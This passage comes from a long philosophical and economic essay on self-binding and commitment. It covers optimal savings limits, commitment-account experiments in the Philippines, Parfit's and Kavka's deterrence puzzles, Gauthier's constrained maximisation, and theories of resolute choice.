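| 0.5 | 30 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 54 | 58.7 | 50 |

A later self with a need of 1.3 would spend as much as the earlier self would want for a need of 1.3 / 0.8, or about 1.63. No need that large can occur, so the earlier self has no reason to allow that much spending. The same is true for every need above 1.2. The best limit is tighter. It is 50, and it constrains the later self whenever the need is above 1. Needs above 1 average 1.25, and 50 is what the earlier self would want to spend at 1.25. The limit is too loose for needs between 1 and 1.25 and too tight for needs above 1.25. At needs below 1, the saver still overspends a little.

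Amador and colleagues also proved that stronger temptation calls for a higher minimum. In the same example:

| β | Minimum saving out of 90 | Share of later selves held at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 0.9 | 38.1 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 43.4 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 45 | all |

A saver can set this rule for herself if she can buy an illiquid asset with the same rate of return. With β at 0.8, she puts 40 into the asset and leaves 50 in her current account.

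A minimum saving requirement is the best rule on its own if and only if, among the needs for which it isn't binding, higher needs do not become rarer too quickly. With β at 0.8, raising θ by 1 per cent must not lower its probability density by more than 6 per cent. If the density falls faster than that, the saver can do better by also forbidding some intermediate amounts of spending. People who would have chosen a forbidden amount must then spend more or less, and where the density falls steeply, enough of them spend less to make the ban beneficial overall.

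Sometimes the best rule even wastes money. Ambrus and Egorov used the same model to explain why banks and retirement accounts charge for early withdrawal. They showed that such a charge can be part of the best contract, even though it looks wasteful in advance because the saver will sometimes pay it. The penalty of 8 in the first example worked the same way.

If needs have no upper limit, the best policy may be no restriction at all. I find this the most troubling result for an agent that wants to bind itself. In a footnote, Amador and colleagues give the example of a Pareto distribution, in which very large needs are rare but always possible. With β at 0.8, the saver should remove all choice if the distribution's exponent, which measures how quickly large needs become rarer, is 5 or more, and none if it is less than 5. To know which policy to choose, she would have to estimate the frequency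 of emergencies that she has probably never had.

An agent can avoid some of this difficulty if someone else can check its reasons. In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared add an audit to the problem. If the loss from each audit is small enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The later self may do anything up to the limit or, if the limit constrains it enough, request an audit and then take whatever action the facts justify. In the first example, an error-free audit that reduced the payoff by 2 would be worth 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8, provided that the drifted self did not request one.

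### Locked savings accounts

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a field experiment in which people could choose to restrict their own future choices. The Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines, offered clients an account that paid the ordinary 4 per cent interest but allowed no withdrawals until a date or balance the client had chosen. The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client provided documents, but nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

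The researchers randomly assigned half of 4,001 clients to receive the offer. A quarter received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and a quarter heard nothing. The analysis covers the 1,777 clients whom the survey team could interview. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account.

After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among people assigned to the offer than among those who heard nothing. That is about four fifths of their average starting balance, though the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The average gain over people who received an encouraging visit was 288 pesos, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, people assigned to the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings than those who had only been encouraged.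 This is the main evidence that the lock itself mattered, and it is less sensitive to a few large savers than the averages are.

Half of the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos, since the lock prevented withdrawals but did not require further deposits. Of the accounts locked until a date the client chose, 110 matured within the year, and the owners of 109 left the money where it was. This suggests that few of them were impatient for the lock to open, although many had hardly anything to withdraw.

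The people who bound themselves may have known that they needed it. Ashraf and colleagues had asked everyone to choose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones, both for now and for six months ahead. Women who were impatient now but patient about the future were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account. For men the difference was 4.6 points and not significant. This fits the idea that people with present bias seek commitment, but a locked account also keeps money away from a spouse or a relative, which could be another reason to open one.

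### Contracts that people fail

A contract to stop smoking is harder to explain as a way of hiding money from relatives. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested one with the same bank in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. A smoker deposited at least 50 pesos, could add more over six months, and then took a urine test. The bank returned his money without interest if he passed, and gave it to charity if he failed or missed the test.

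Marketers recruited 2,000 smokers in the street and offered the contract to 781 of them at random. Only 83 (11 per cent) signed. After a year, when no deposits were at stake, the researchers gave a surprise test to everyone they could find. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on the assumptions made about those who took no test. This was an increase of more than a third in a low quit rate. A second group received pictures of diseased lungs and similar warnings to carry in their wallets, which had no detectable effect.

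Yet 66 per cent of the smokers who signed failed and lost their deposits. They had staked 277 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. Giné and colleagues suggest that the signers may have overestimated their resolve, or may have known they would probably fail but thought a better chance of quitting was worth the money. The second explanation is reasonable for any one smoker, since a bet can be worth making even if it usually loses. It is less convincing for those who stopped making deposits after a few weeks, because they had too little at stake to change their behaviour.

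In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) let people design their own contracts. She randomly offered some of the 913 low-income people in her sample, again in the Philippines, an account with regular instalments. Each client chose a goal, a weekly payment and a penalty. John writes in her summary for the World Bank that if a client fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, the offer raised bank savings by about three times as much as an account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and paid the penalty.

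John's suggested explanation is that the penalties were too small, as the penalty of 8 was in the earlier example. An agent that believes its drifted self would pay at most 6 to depart expects to gain 1.2 from the contract. If that self would in fact pay 20, the agent loses 2.4. Partial self-knowledge can therefore leave an agent worse off than complete ignorance, because an agent with no idea that it might depart would not have signed. An agent that foresaw its behaviour exactly would have chosen a larger penalty or none.

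### Does wanting a rope show self-knowledge?

Economists have often treated demand for commitment as a sign of sophistication, since a naive agent sees no need for it. The smokers in the Philippines fit that description only in part. When Giné and colleagues questioned them before offering the contract, two thirds of those who later signed said they already tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke, compared with half of those who declined, though the difference was not significant after controlling for other characteristics. The signers were also more optimistic. Before the offer, 74 per cent of them had said that they would quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of those who declined, but only about a third of the signers passed the test. Many of them seem to have known that they would be tempted, but not how strongly.

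A lack of demand for commitment is just as hard to interpret. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, list as open questions why markets offer so little pure commitment and why people usually pay so little for it, even in laboratory experiments designed to measure demand for it. One possible answer is that people are naive about their future lapses. Another is that they foresee the lapses well enough but expect too many surprises to want to limit their options.

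An agent that expects to be tempted also needs some idea of how many of its departures from the plan would be mistakes before binding is worthwhile. If it relies on a penalty, it needs some idea of how large a penalty it would accept to make those mistakes. Experience helps with setting the penalty, since a smoker who has broken three contracts has learned that the stakes were too low. It helps less with judging how many departures would be mistakes, because a binding that works prevents the agent from seeing what would have happened without it. A saver whose account stayed locked in August never finds out what she would have spent the money on, or whether she would have been glad by December that she spent it. She would learn more by leaving part of her savings unlocked and recording what she spent and why.

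## Can an agent gain by giving itself different preferences?

The savers and smokers in the last section restricted themselves so that they would stick to their plans. An agent can also change itself to affect what others do. If others can tell how it would act in a situation that hasn't arisen, they may treat it differently now, and it may gain even if the situation never arises.

### The armed robber

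In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a robber who breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold. The robber will start shooting the man's children unless he opens it within five minutes, and the police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family anyway, because they could describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill one child to prove that he is serious.

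The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, and is soon reeling around the room and telling the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, and he is also less likely to write down the robber's number plate, so the robber can only run. The man may hurt himself or his children before the drug wears off, but he has no gun, and this risk is much smaller than the one he escaped. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, because it was rational for the man to take the drug even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

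Parfit named the case after the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) the man remembers reading. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) credits Schelling with the general point that someone who wants to deter others may do better by being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information. Being visibly rational is a disadvantage here because the robber knows that a sane father will respond to threats.

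If the man were alone in the house, he would have no reason to take the drug. He benefits from the robber's reaction to his new disposition, not from anything the disposition makes him do. Kavka calls the effects of an intention "autonomous" when they don't depend on anyone carrying it out. For example, a small country that intends to resist any invasion, even suicidally, may deter invaders and never have to fight.

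### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Kavka's main example is a nuclear power, N, that expects its rival to attack unless N really intends to retaliate. N can't bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million, most of them innocent. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is 50 per cent if N does not intend to retaliate and 1 per cent if it does.

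Expected deaths without the intention = 0.5 × 100 million = 50 million

Expected deaths with the intention = 0.01 × 200 million = 2 million

N therefore has a strong moral reason to form the intention. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating will kill 100 million people and save nobody.

Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend something it would be wrong to do. This contradicts the common belief that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. He thought the belief was plausible because most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention is unusual because, if it succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises. N's leaders can want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

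Kavka also concluded that rational and morally good leaders could not form the intention to retaliate. Leaders who don't treat the moral reasons against retaliation as conclusive aren't good, and leaders who do but are still disposed to retaliate aren't rational. Rational and good leaders could vow to retaliate, but they would only be trying to form the intention. Vengeful leaders could form it easily. Kavka later reduced this problem to a bet about drinking a toxin, which the next section discusses.

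N's leaders may therefore have a moral reason to corrupt themselves. A defender whose threats are not credible can hand control of the weapons to people who crave revenge, or to a machine that fires automatically. Kavka pointed out that the defender can also make its own future self vengeful and leave that self in control. The leaders would need something like a re-education programme that changed their values from outside, because they could not become vengeful merely by deciding to. A lazy but ambitious student does something similar when he enrols at a demanding college and hopes to pick up his classmates' habits.

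A good person who tries to become vengeful will probably fail, but Kavka argued that when enough lives are at stake, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Bluffing may be more promising, but he replied that the person can bluff and attempt self-corruption together. He also considered leaders who are already vengeful, who by the same argument would be wrong to reform.

Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice their moral integrity, because anyone justified in doing so would still have it. Kavka replied that starting the re-education may be right even though the person it produces is worse.

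The argument depends on the moral assumption that the most useful act is right when it would prevent a disaster and involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Someone who thinks we must never make ourselves less virtuous, whatever the consequences, can reject Kavka's conclusion about self-corruption. Kavka acknowledged this but thought such a view gave too little weight to the people who would die.

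### Is it rational to carry out the threat?

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that if it was rational for N to form the intention, it would also be rational for N to carry it out. On his account, a disposition is rational if having it benefits the agent, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) uses this account to defend keeping an agreement as rational even when breaking it would benefit the agent more. People who break agreements whenever it suits them may find that nobody makes agreements with them, so they would benefit from being trustworthy.

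This approach makes the drugged man's behaviour rational in the robber case. Gauthier defended that result by pointing out that the man's crazy behaviour is useful, since it convinces the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, then changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, which means the man's behaviour no longer has to convince anyone. He burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and this only harms him. Gauthier would still have to call it rational, because it comes from a useful disposition.

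Parfit's other example takes place on a desert island, where two people can read each other's dispositions. One has a bomb and has made himself always carry out his threats, even if he will die too. He uses this to enslave the other, who frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Later, the first man forgets that the other has changed and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The second man knows the threat is real but ignores it, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut.

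Gauthier at first accepted that refusing was rational. He later said that an agent need not stick to a disposition once the agent knows that having it has made its life worse. Parfit replied by supposing that the disposition had already saved the second man's life, and that a rescue party had just landed on the beach. In that case, acquiring the disposition has done him more good than harm, so even Gauthier's revised view implies that he should refuse the coconut and die just before he would have been rescued. Parfit suggested a further revision that avoids this result, but it no longer supports keeping every promise.

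| An act is rational if it comes from a disposition that | Is it rational to refuse the coconut? | Is it rational to keep a promise one could secretly break? |
|---|---|---|
| the agent had good reason to acquire | Yes | Yes |
| the agent still has reason to think it was better to acquire | Yes, if it once saved his life | Yes |
| benefits the agent at the time of the act | No | No |

Trustworthiness helps people while they are negotiating an agreement. Once the other side has done its part, someone who could cheat in secret would do better not to be trustworthy. Gauthier needs a view on which the man should hand over the coconut and the negotiator should keep his promise, and none of the three views supports both conclusions.

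Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. But N's policy requires only the intention to retaliate. Parfit regards the retaliation itself as an unwelcome side effect, and someone can accept the risk of retaliating without thinking it rational to retaliate.

Parfit seems right that a disposition can be worth having even if it causes some irrational acts. He and Gauthier agree about which dispositions to acquire, so their disagreement about whether such acts are rational has practical consequences only if an agent can't become disposed to do something it believes is irrational. The agent would then need to change its beliefs about rationality, perhaps by paying a hypnotist who also made it forget why it had changed them. The new beliefs might be useful without being true, just as a demon could reward people for falsely believing that a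 rational act requires a pink bow tie.

### Changing the preference instead

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, suggests that N's leaders could solve their problem by changing what they want. They now want to minimise harm. They can see that there would probably be less harm if they wanted, for its own sake, to retaliate after an attack, so they adopt that preference. If an attack comes, they most want to retaliate. At each stage they maximise expected utility according to the preferences they have at the time, and they never do anything they consider irrational.

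The leaders have an instrumental reason for adopting the new preference, but the preference itself is fundamental. They would keep it even after an attack it had failed to prevent. If they would drop it then, their rival could foresee this and would have nothing to fear. However, MacIntosh thinks the leaders should adopt a preference for retaliating only against attackers whom their readiness to retaliate could have influenced, because this deters just as well and risks less pointless killing.

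Kavka objected that if each preference is justified only by serving an earlier one, then nothing ultimately justifies any of them. MacIntosh answered that an agent's first preferences don't need a justification. Someone born liking chocolate can reasonably go on liking it, unless he would get more chocolate by liking something else.

MacIntosh's account of how the change happens is less convincing. He thinks that a rational agent acquires the new preference as soon as it sees the advantage of having it, just as it acquires a belief on seeing good evidence. But evidence for a belief bears on whether it is true, while the advantages of wanting to retaliate give N's leaders no reason to like retaliation itself. The man in Parfit's story needed a drug, and Kavka's leaders needed re-education. MacIntosh allows that an agent could arrange to be conditioned in a similar way, which seems more realistic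 for people, though a program that could edit its own utility function might not need conditioning.

The earlier self chose this kind of change, so it isn't value drift, but it can still be hard to undo. The drug wears off after the robber leaves, whereas N's leaders will judge any proposal to change back by their new preferences, which favor retaliation. If they have overestimated how much their vengefulness deters the enemy, they may not care enough to correct the mistake.

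### How reliably must others detect it?

The robber could easily see what the drug had done, but most dispositions are harder to detect. Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly, and built a model to show how accurate these judgments have to be.

The model has two types of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone he expects to cooperate in return, even when he could gain by cheating. They meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. The payoffs to one player are:

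| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| He cooperates | 2/3 | 0 |
| He defects | 1 | 1/3 |

Some game theorists object that a rational player can't cooperate here, because the payoffs already describe what he would choose. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, replies that payoffs can instead describe what a player would choose if the outcome depended on him alone. That leaves open how he should act when the outcome also depends on someone else.

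Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. A constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward maximiser wrongly cooperates and is exploited with probability q. In all other cases both players defect and each get 1/3.

A constrained maximiser therefore starts from 1/3. With probability rp, he and a fellow cooperator recognise each other and he gains another 1/3. With probability (1 − r)q, someone exploits him and he loses 1/3. A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1/3, and with probability rq he exploits someone and gains 2/3.

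Constrained maximiser's average = 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

Straightforward maximiser's average = 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained maximiser does better if:

rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq

rp > (r + 1)q

p/q > (r + 1)/r

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited. The table shows the required ratio for other values of r. It also shows the average payoffs when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a ratio of 4.

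| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | Constrained maximiser's average | Straightforward maximiser's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 2.33 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

With a ratio of 4, constrained maximisers do better only when they make up more than a third of the population. If people tend to copy whoever is doing best, cooperation spreads above that share and dies out below it. The first cooperators in a population of cheats would lose by cooperating unless they were almost never exploited.

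Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, corrected the model to allow for accidental exploitation. When two constrained maximisers meet, it can happen that only one recognises the other, so that one cooperates while the other defects. With these payoffs, the correction helps constrained maximisers as a group. The defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0, an average of 1/2, compared with 1/3 each if both had defected.

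Franssen's other criticism is more damaging. He argued that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single person joining a population that simply follows rules. The newcomer can treat r as fixed and check whether p/q is high enough. If everyone is choosing a disposition at the same time, r depends on what they all choose, and they can't use the formula to work out what to expect from one another.

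### A utility function with a conscience

A constrained maximiser keeps his old preferences and sometimes acts against them. The economist Robert Frank considered changing the preferences themselves. In his 1987 article *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?*, he answered yes, provided that other people could recognise a conscience well enough.

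Suppose someone in Gauthier's game feels guilt equivalent to a loss of 0.5 whenever he cheats a person who has cooperated with him. Cheating is now worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to him, so he prefers to cooperate and get 2/3. Any guilt greater than 1/3 would have the same effect. He feels no guilt about defecting against a cheat, so cheats can exploit him only if they fool him. He still maximises his utility, and people who can see that he would feel guilty have a reason to trust him.

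Frank thought that emotions could show others that a person has a conscience, because some of their outward signs, such as blushing, are hard to control. He expected honest and dishonest people to coexist, and one possible reason is that checking other people's honesty takes effort. Suppose that a check is always accurate but lowers the checker's payoff by 1/30, and that honest people who don't check simply cooperate. Exposing a cheat spares an honest person a loss of 1/3, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 10 per cent of people are cheats. Below that level nobody checks and cheats prosper, while above it all honest people check and cheats find no victims, so the population settles at about 10 per cent cheats. However, honesty can't get started if fewer than 10 per cent of people are honest, because they then lose more by checking than they gain by finding each other.

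### When payoffs select preferences

Few people deliberately choose a conscience, so economists have also studied models in which people acquire their preferences through inheritance or imitation rather than choice. People in these models act on the preferences they have, but the preferences that spread are those that bring the highest material payoffs.

Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, studied the case in which nobody can observe anyone else's preferences. They proved that behaviour must settle at a Nash equilibrium of the material game, where nobody could raise their payoff by changing only their own behaviour. In Gauthier's game, everyone would defect. A hidden conscience lowers its owner's payoff by 1/3 each time it makes him cooperate, and because others can't see it, it doesn't make them more likely to cooperate with him.

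The result is very different when everyone can observe everyone else's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed in *Evolution of Preferences* that a stable outcome must then be efficient. Universal defection is not stable, because a few newcomers could defect against everyone else but cooperate with each other. They would get a payoff of 1/3 with most people and 2/3 with each other, so their numbers would grow.

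In the 2007 model, even a very small chance of observing preferences can destabilise an inefficient outcome. In Gauthier's model, by contrast, the first cooperators need a very high ratio of p to q. The results differ because people in the 2007 model either observe a partner's preferences correctly or observe nothing. They never mistake a cheat for a cooperator, so newcomers who cooperate only when they recognise each other have a q of zero, and any positive p is enough. Mistaken trust is therefore a bigger obstacle to starting cooperation than a lack of information.

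Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, found that in almost every game, and for almost every type of distortion of a player's preferences, the player gains from having at least a little of it, because of how the other players respond. Selection by payoffs will therefore not produce a population of people who simply maximise their payoffs.

Two farmers supply milk to the same town. Milk costs nothing to produce, and the price per churn is 12 minus the total number of churns. If both farmers care only about profit, they supply 4 churns each, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one farmer comes to enjoy selling milk for its own sake, as if each churn brought him an extra 3, the other knows that his rival will supply more, so he supplies less.

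| | First farmer's profit | Second farmer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both care only about profit | 16 | 16 |
| The first enjoys selling, and the second knows | 18 | 9 |
| The first enjoys selling, and the second doesn't know | 13.75 | 10 |
| Each chooses the most profitable enjoyment, and both know | 11.52 | 11.52 |

The first farmer gains 2 from his new taste if his rival knows about it and loses 2.25 if his rival doesn't. When both farmers can choose their tastes, each does best with a taste for selling worth 2.4 per churn, and both end up much poorer than when they started. The result for fully observable preferences doesn't apply to them because it assumes that any preference can appear, and these farmers can choose only how much to enjoy selling. They can't adopt a preference for holding back only when the other farmer would do the same.

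### Hidden and faked preferences

A preference that others cannot see affects an agent only through the acts it causes. If the agent can also fake a preference, it may get the benefits of seeming to have it without those acts. Parfit objected to Gauthier that it is best to seem trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. Gauthier at first replied that people are too translucent to hide such readiness. He later gave up that claim and suggested that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would outweigh what one loses by keeping promises one could have broken. Parfit asked what those benefits could be if an insincere promise works just as well.

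Gauthier's model leads to the same conclusion. If cheats can imitate constrained maximisers perfectly, q, the chance of being exploited, rises to equal p. The ratio p/q is then 1, but it would have to be more than 2 for constrained maximisers to do better than cheats, even if the whole population were constrained maximisers. Constrained maximisers get p/3 less than cheats on average, however common they are.

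Keeping up the imitation may reduce a cheat's payoff, though. If it does so by more than p/3 per meeting, he does worse than a real constrained maximiser. With p at 0.8, a reduction of 0.27 would be enough. A signal that can be faked can therefore still work, as long as faking it loses a cheat more than he gains by never cooperating. A blush might meet this condition among people who meet face to face, but a written assurance takes almost no effort to fake.

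Better detection would also benefit people who make threats. Parfit imagined cheap and accurate lie detectors that made everyone transparent. People could then prove that they were trustworthy, but they could also prove that they would carry out any threat, and use this to enslave others. He thought that most people would do best to become both trustworthy and immune to threats. Their immunity would keep them safe from anyone who remembered it, but not from someone who forgot it, as the man with the bomb did.

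## Can an agent keep to a plan without being bound?

Every method described so far changes something besides the agent's decision. Ulysses gave up an option, the smokers staked money, and N's leaders tried to change what they wanted. A resolute agent would carry out its plan without any of these methods, even though it foresaw that it would prefer to abandon the plan. If the agent that would pay up to 20 for a device that forces it to wait for its 100 were resolute, it could wait without the device and keep the 20.

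Bermúdez explains in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality* why this behaviour puzzles decision theorists. Suppose a woman has agreed to drive her friends home and turns down a drink. If she wants to drive safely more than she wants the drink, she is doing what she most wants, and it is hard to see how she is exercising self-control. If she wants the drink more, then according to standard theory she should have it, because only her preferences at the moment of choice matter. A defender of resolute choice has to show that such an agent is both possible and rational.

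### The toxin puzzle

In 1983, Kavka published a very hard test of whether an agent can keep to a plan without being bound. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to keep the money. She may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

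Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But in the afternoon, drinking will bring her only a day of illness, whether or not the money has arrived, so if she is rational she won't drink. She can work this out at midnight, and she can't intend to do something she is confident she won't do. A clear-headed person therefore seems unable to earn the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) points out that superstitious people may do better. Someone who fears bad luck if she takes the money and doesn't drink can be fairly sure that she will drink, though she can't plan to acquire this fear.

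In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) traces the difficulty to two principles from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The "linking principle" is that an agent must not form an intention that it believes it should rationally abandon when the time comes. The "standard view" is that what the agent should do at that time depends on how it ranks its options then.

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) describes a diner for whom the same principles cause trouble. She likes wine but wants to work after dinner, so as a general pattern she prefers one glass to two. She knows in advance that halfway through the meal she will briefly prefer a second glass, just this once. On the standard view she should then drink it, so by the linking principle she can't rationally resolve to stop at one. If she accepts both principles, she can keep to one glass only by asking someone to take the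 bottle away.

The diner's preference changes during the meal and changes back later, while the woman with the toxin has the same preferences throughout. Even at midnight, she would like to have the money without drinking the toxin.

### Following the best procedure

Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), rejects the standard view. His resolute agent compares whole plans before starting and then follows the best one. The diner refuses the second glass because "one glass" was the better plan. The woman compares "don't intend to drink", which earns her nothing, with "intend to drink, and drink", which brings a million dollars and a day of illness. "Intend to drink, and don't" would be better still, but someone who foresees her own choices can't adopt it as a plan, so she drinks.

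Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, also defends drinking the toxin. In MacIntosh's (2022) summary, Gauthier starts from the aim that one's life should go as well as possible. The correct way to deliberate is the one that best serves this aim, and it determines which intentions and acts are rational. Always picking the best act available at the time can't be the best way to deliberate, because someone who does so gets nothing from the billionaire.

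Gauthier's exception for dispositions that have made the agent's life worse also applies to intentions. It doesn't excuse the woman from drinking, because she is better off with a million dollars and a day of illness than with neither.

Parfit's objection to useful dispositions applies here. The woman can agree that it was worth becoming someone who drinks the toxin, and still ask why she should make herself ill now. Holton objects that resolute choice leaves the agent too little to do at that moment, as if she were a machine locked into her plan. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that the rationality of the intention transfers to the act. One argument for the transfer treats the intention as a promise to oneself, but Levy replies that intending to do something is not promising to do it.

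Sun (2023) argues in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that resolving to do something gives a person a new reason to do it, much as a promise would. One objection is that people could then make any act more reasonable merely by resolving to do it. Another is that a promise to oneself seems easy to escape, since the person who made it can release herself. The woman with the toxin would have every reason to release herself by the afternoon, while the diner has a later self who still wants to work.

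Andreou (2022), in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that the two sides are comparing different things. Gauthier judges a way of deliberating by its results as a whole, while his critics judge an act by what it achieves at one point in time. Andreou argues that the verdicts no longer conflict if we judge both as wholes, or both through time. Drinking is the last part of a profitable course of action and is also pointless at three o'clock. This removes the apparent paradox, but the woman holding the vial still needs to know which kind of evaluation should guide her.

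### Plans and regret

Bratman wants to support the diner without recommending drinking the toxin. He starts from the fact that people have limited time to think and need to coordinate their actions over weeks and years. Plans would be useless for this if people reconsidered them at every step. He concludes that an agent should normally keep to an earlier intention unless there is something wrong with it.

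This default is enough when the agent's preferences don't settle the matter. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* retells John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and that they are not equally good either. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and at its foot he may reasonably turn back, since neither remaining option is better. But he has then damaged Isaac's trust for nothing, and would have done better to stay at home. He would have avoided this by treating his first decision as settled.

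The default normally gives way when the agent clearly prefers something else. Bratman calls sticking to a policy regardless "policy worship", so he needs a further reason for the diner to refuse the second glass of wine. His reason is that she will later regret drinking it, and will be glad if she refuses. A planning agent cares how she will see things when the plan is complete, so her brief preference for more wine loses its usual authority. Bratman also argues that the policy has a better claim to represent what she wants, because it organises her life over time, while the wish for one more glass guides only her present reasoning.

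The plan to drink the toxin fails this no-regret condition. If the woman has the million and doesn't drink, she will end the day rich, healthy and free of regret. Bratman's theory therefore gives her no reason to drink, and by the linking principle she can't rationally intend to.

Holton objects that it can be rational to keep a commitment that fails the condition that the agent would be glad to have kept it and sorry to have abandoned it. In his example, Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara. He vows to stay with whichever woman he is with, and he loses the trust of both. He should clearly commit himself to one of them. But he may be so contented that he would regret neither choice, or so discontented that he would regret both. Either way, neither commitment would meet the condition.

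The condition also protects plans only against temporary changes of preference, like that of Bratman's diner, who gets her old preferences back before bedtime. If an agent's values drift permanently, its later self will be glad that it abandoned the plan. The men who ate the lotus, for example, might never have regretted staying.

### Refusing to reconsider

In Holton's own account, willpower acts earlier, before the agent compares its options again. He defines a resolution as an intention to do something plus a second intention not to let temptation deflect the first. A smoker who resolves to quit intends both not to smoke and not to reconsider the decision.

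She needs the further intention because temptation can change her judgment as well as her desires. After a bad day she may sincerely conclude that one cigarette would do no harm. If she reconsiders, she will smoke, and she will think she is right to. Holton argues that it can be rational for her not to reconsider, since she has good reason to distrust the conclusion she would reach.

That reason is missing in the toxin case. Nothing distorts the woman's judgment in the afternoon, and if she thinks about the vial, she will correctly conclude that drinking is pointless. She might earn the million if she could rely on herself not to think about the vial, but it is harder to see why she should avoid thinking about it.

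| | The second glass | The toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | She has someone remove the bottle. | She can't form the intention and earns nothing. |
| McClennen and Gauthier | She refuses because one glass was the better plan. | She drinks and earns the million. |
| Bratman | She refuses because she would regret drinking it. | She would not regret leaving it, so she can't rationally intend to drink. |
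| Holton | She refuses without reopening the question. | She has no reason to distrust her later judgment. |

*Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a difficulty for accounts of this kind. Temptation makes the reasons for smoking vivid, and if that would defeat the intention not to smoke, it is unclear why an intention not to reconsider should survive.

In a well-known experiment that Bermúdez describes, students who snacked on radishes instead of freshly baked cookies gave up sooner on a difficult geometric puzzle. The researchers inferred that resisting the cookies had used up a limited supply of willpower. A later replication project across many laboratories found little evidence of the effect, so we should not assume that resolve runs out in this way.

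### One choice as a precedent

Ainslie (2015), a psychiatrist, explains willpower without requiring the agent to act against its present preferences. He suggests that people treat a choice as a test case for similar choices later. Someone who gives in to a glass of wine tonight has less reason to expect that she will hold out on other nights, so her choice puts much more at stake than one glass. He calls the limits people set in this way "personal rules".

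The explanation relies on hyperbolic discounting. In the earlier choice between 60 now and 100 tomorrow, an agent that divides each reward by one plus the delay in days values the options at 60 and 50. Now suppose the same choice recurs every two days, and the agent believes it will always choose as it does today.

| Day of choice | Value today of taking 60 | Value today of waiting for 100 | Running totals |
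|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 against 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 80 against 75 |
| 4 | 12 | 16.7 | 92 against 91.7 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 12.5 | 100.6 against 104.2 |

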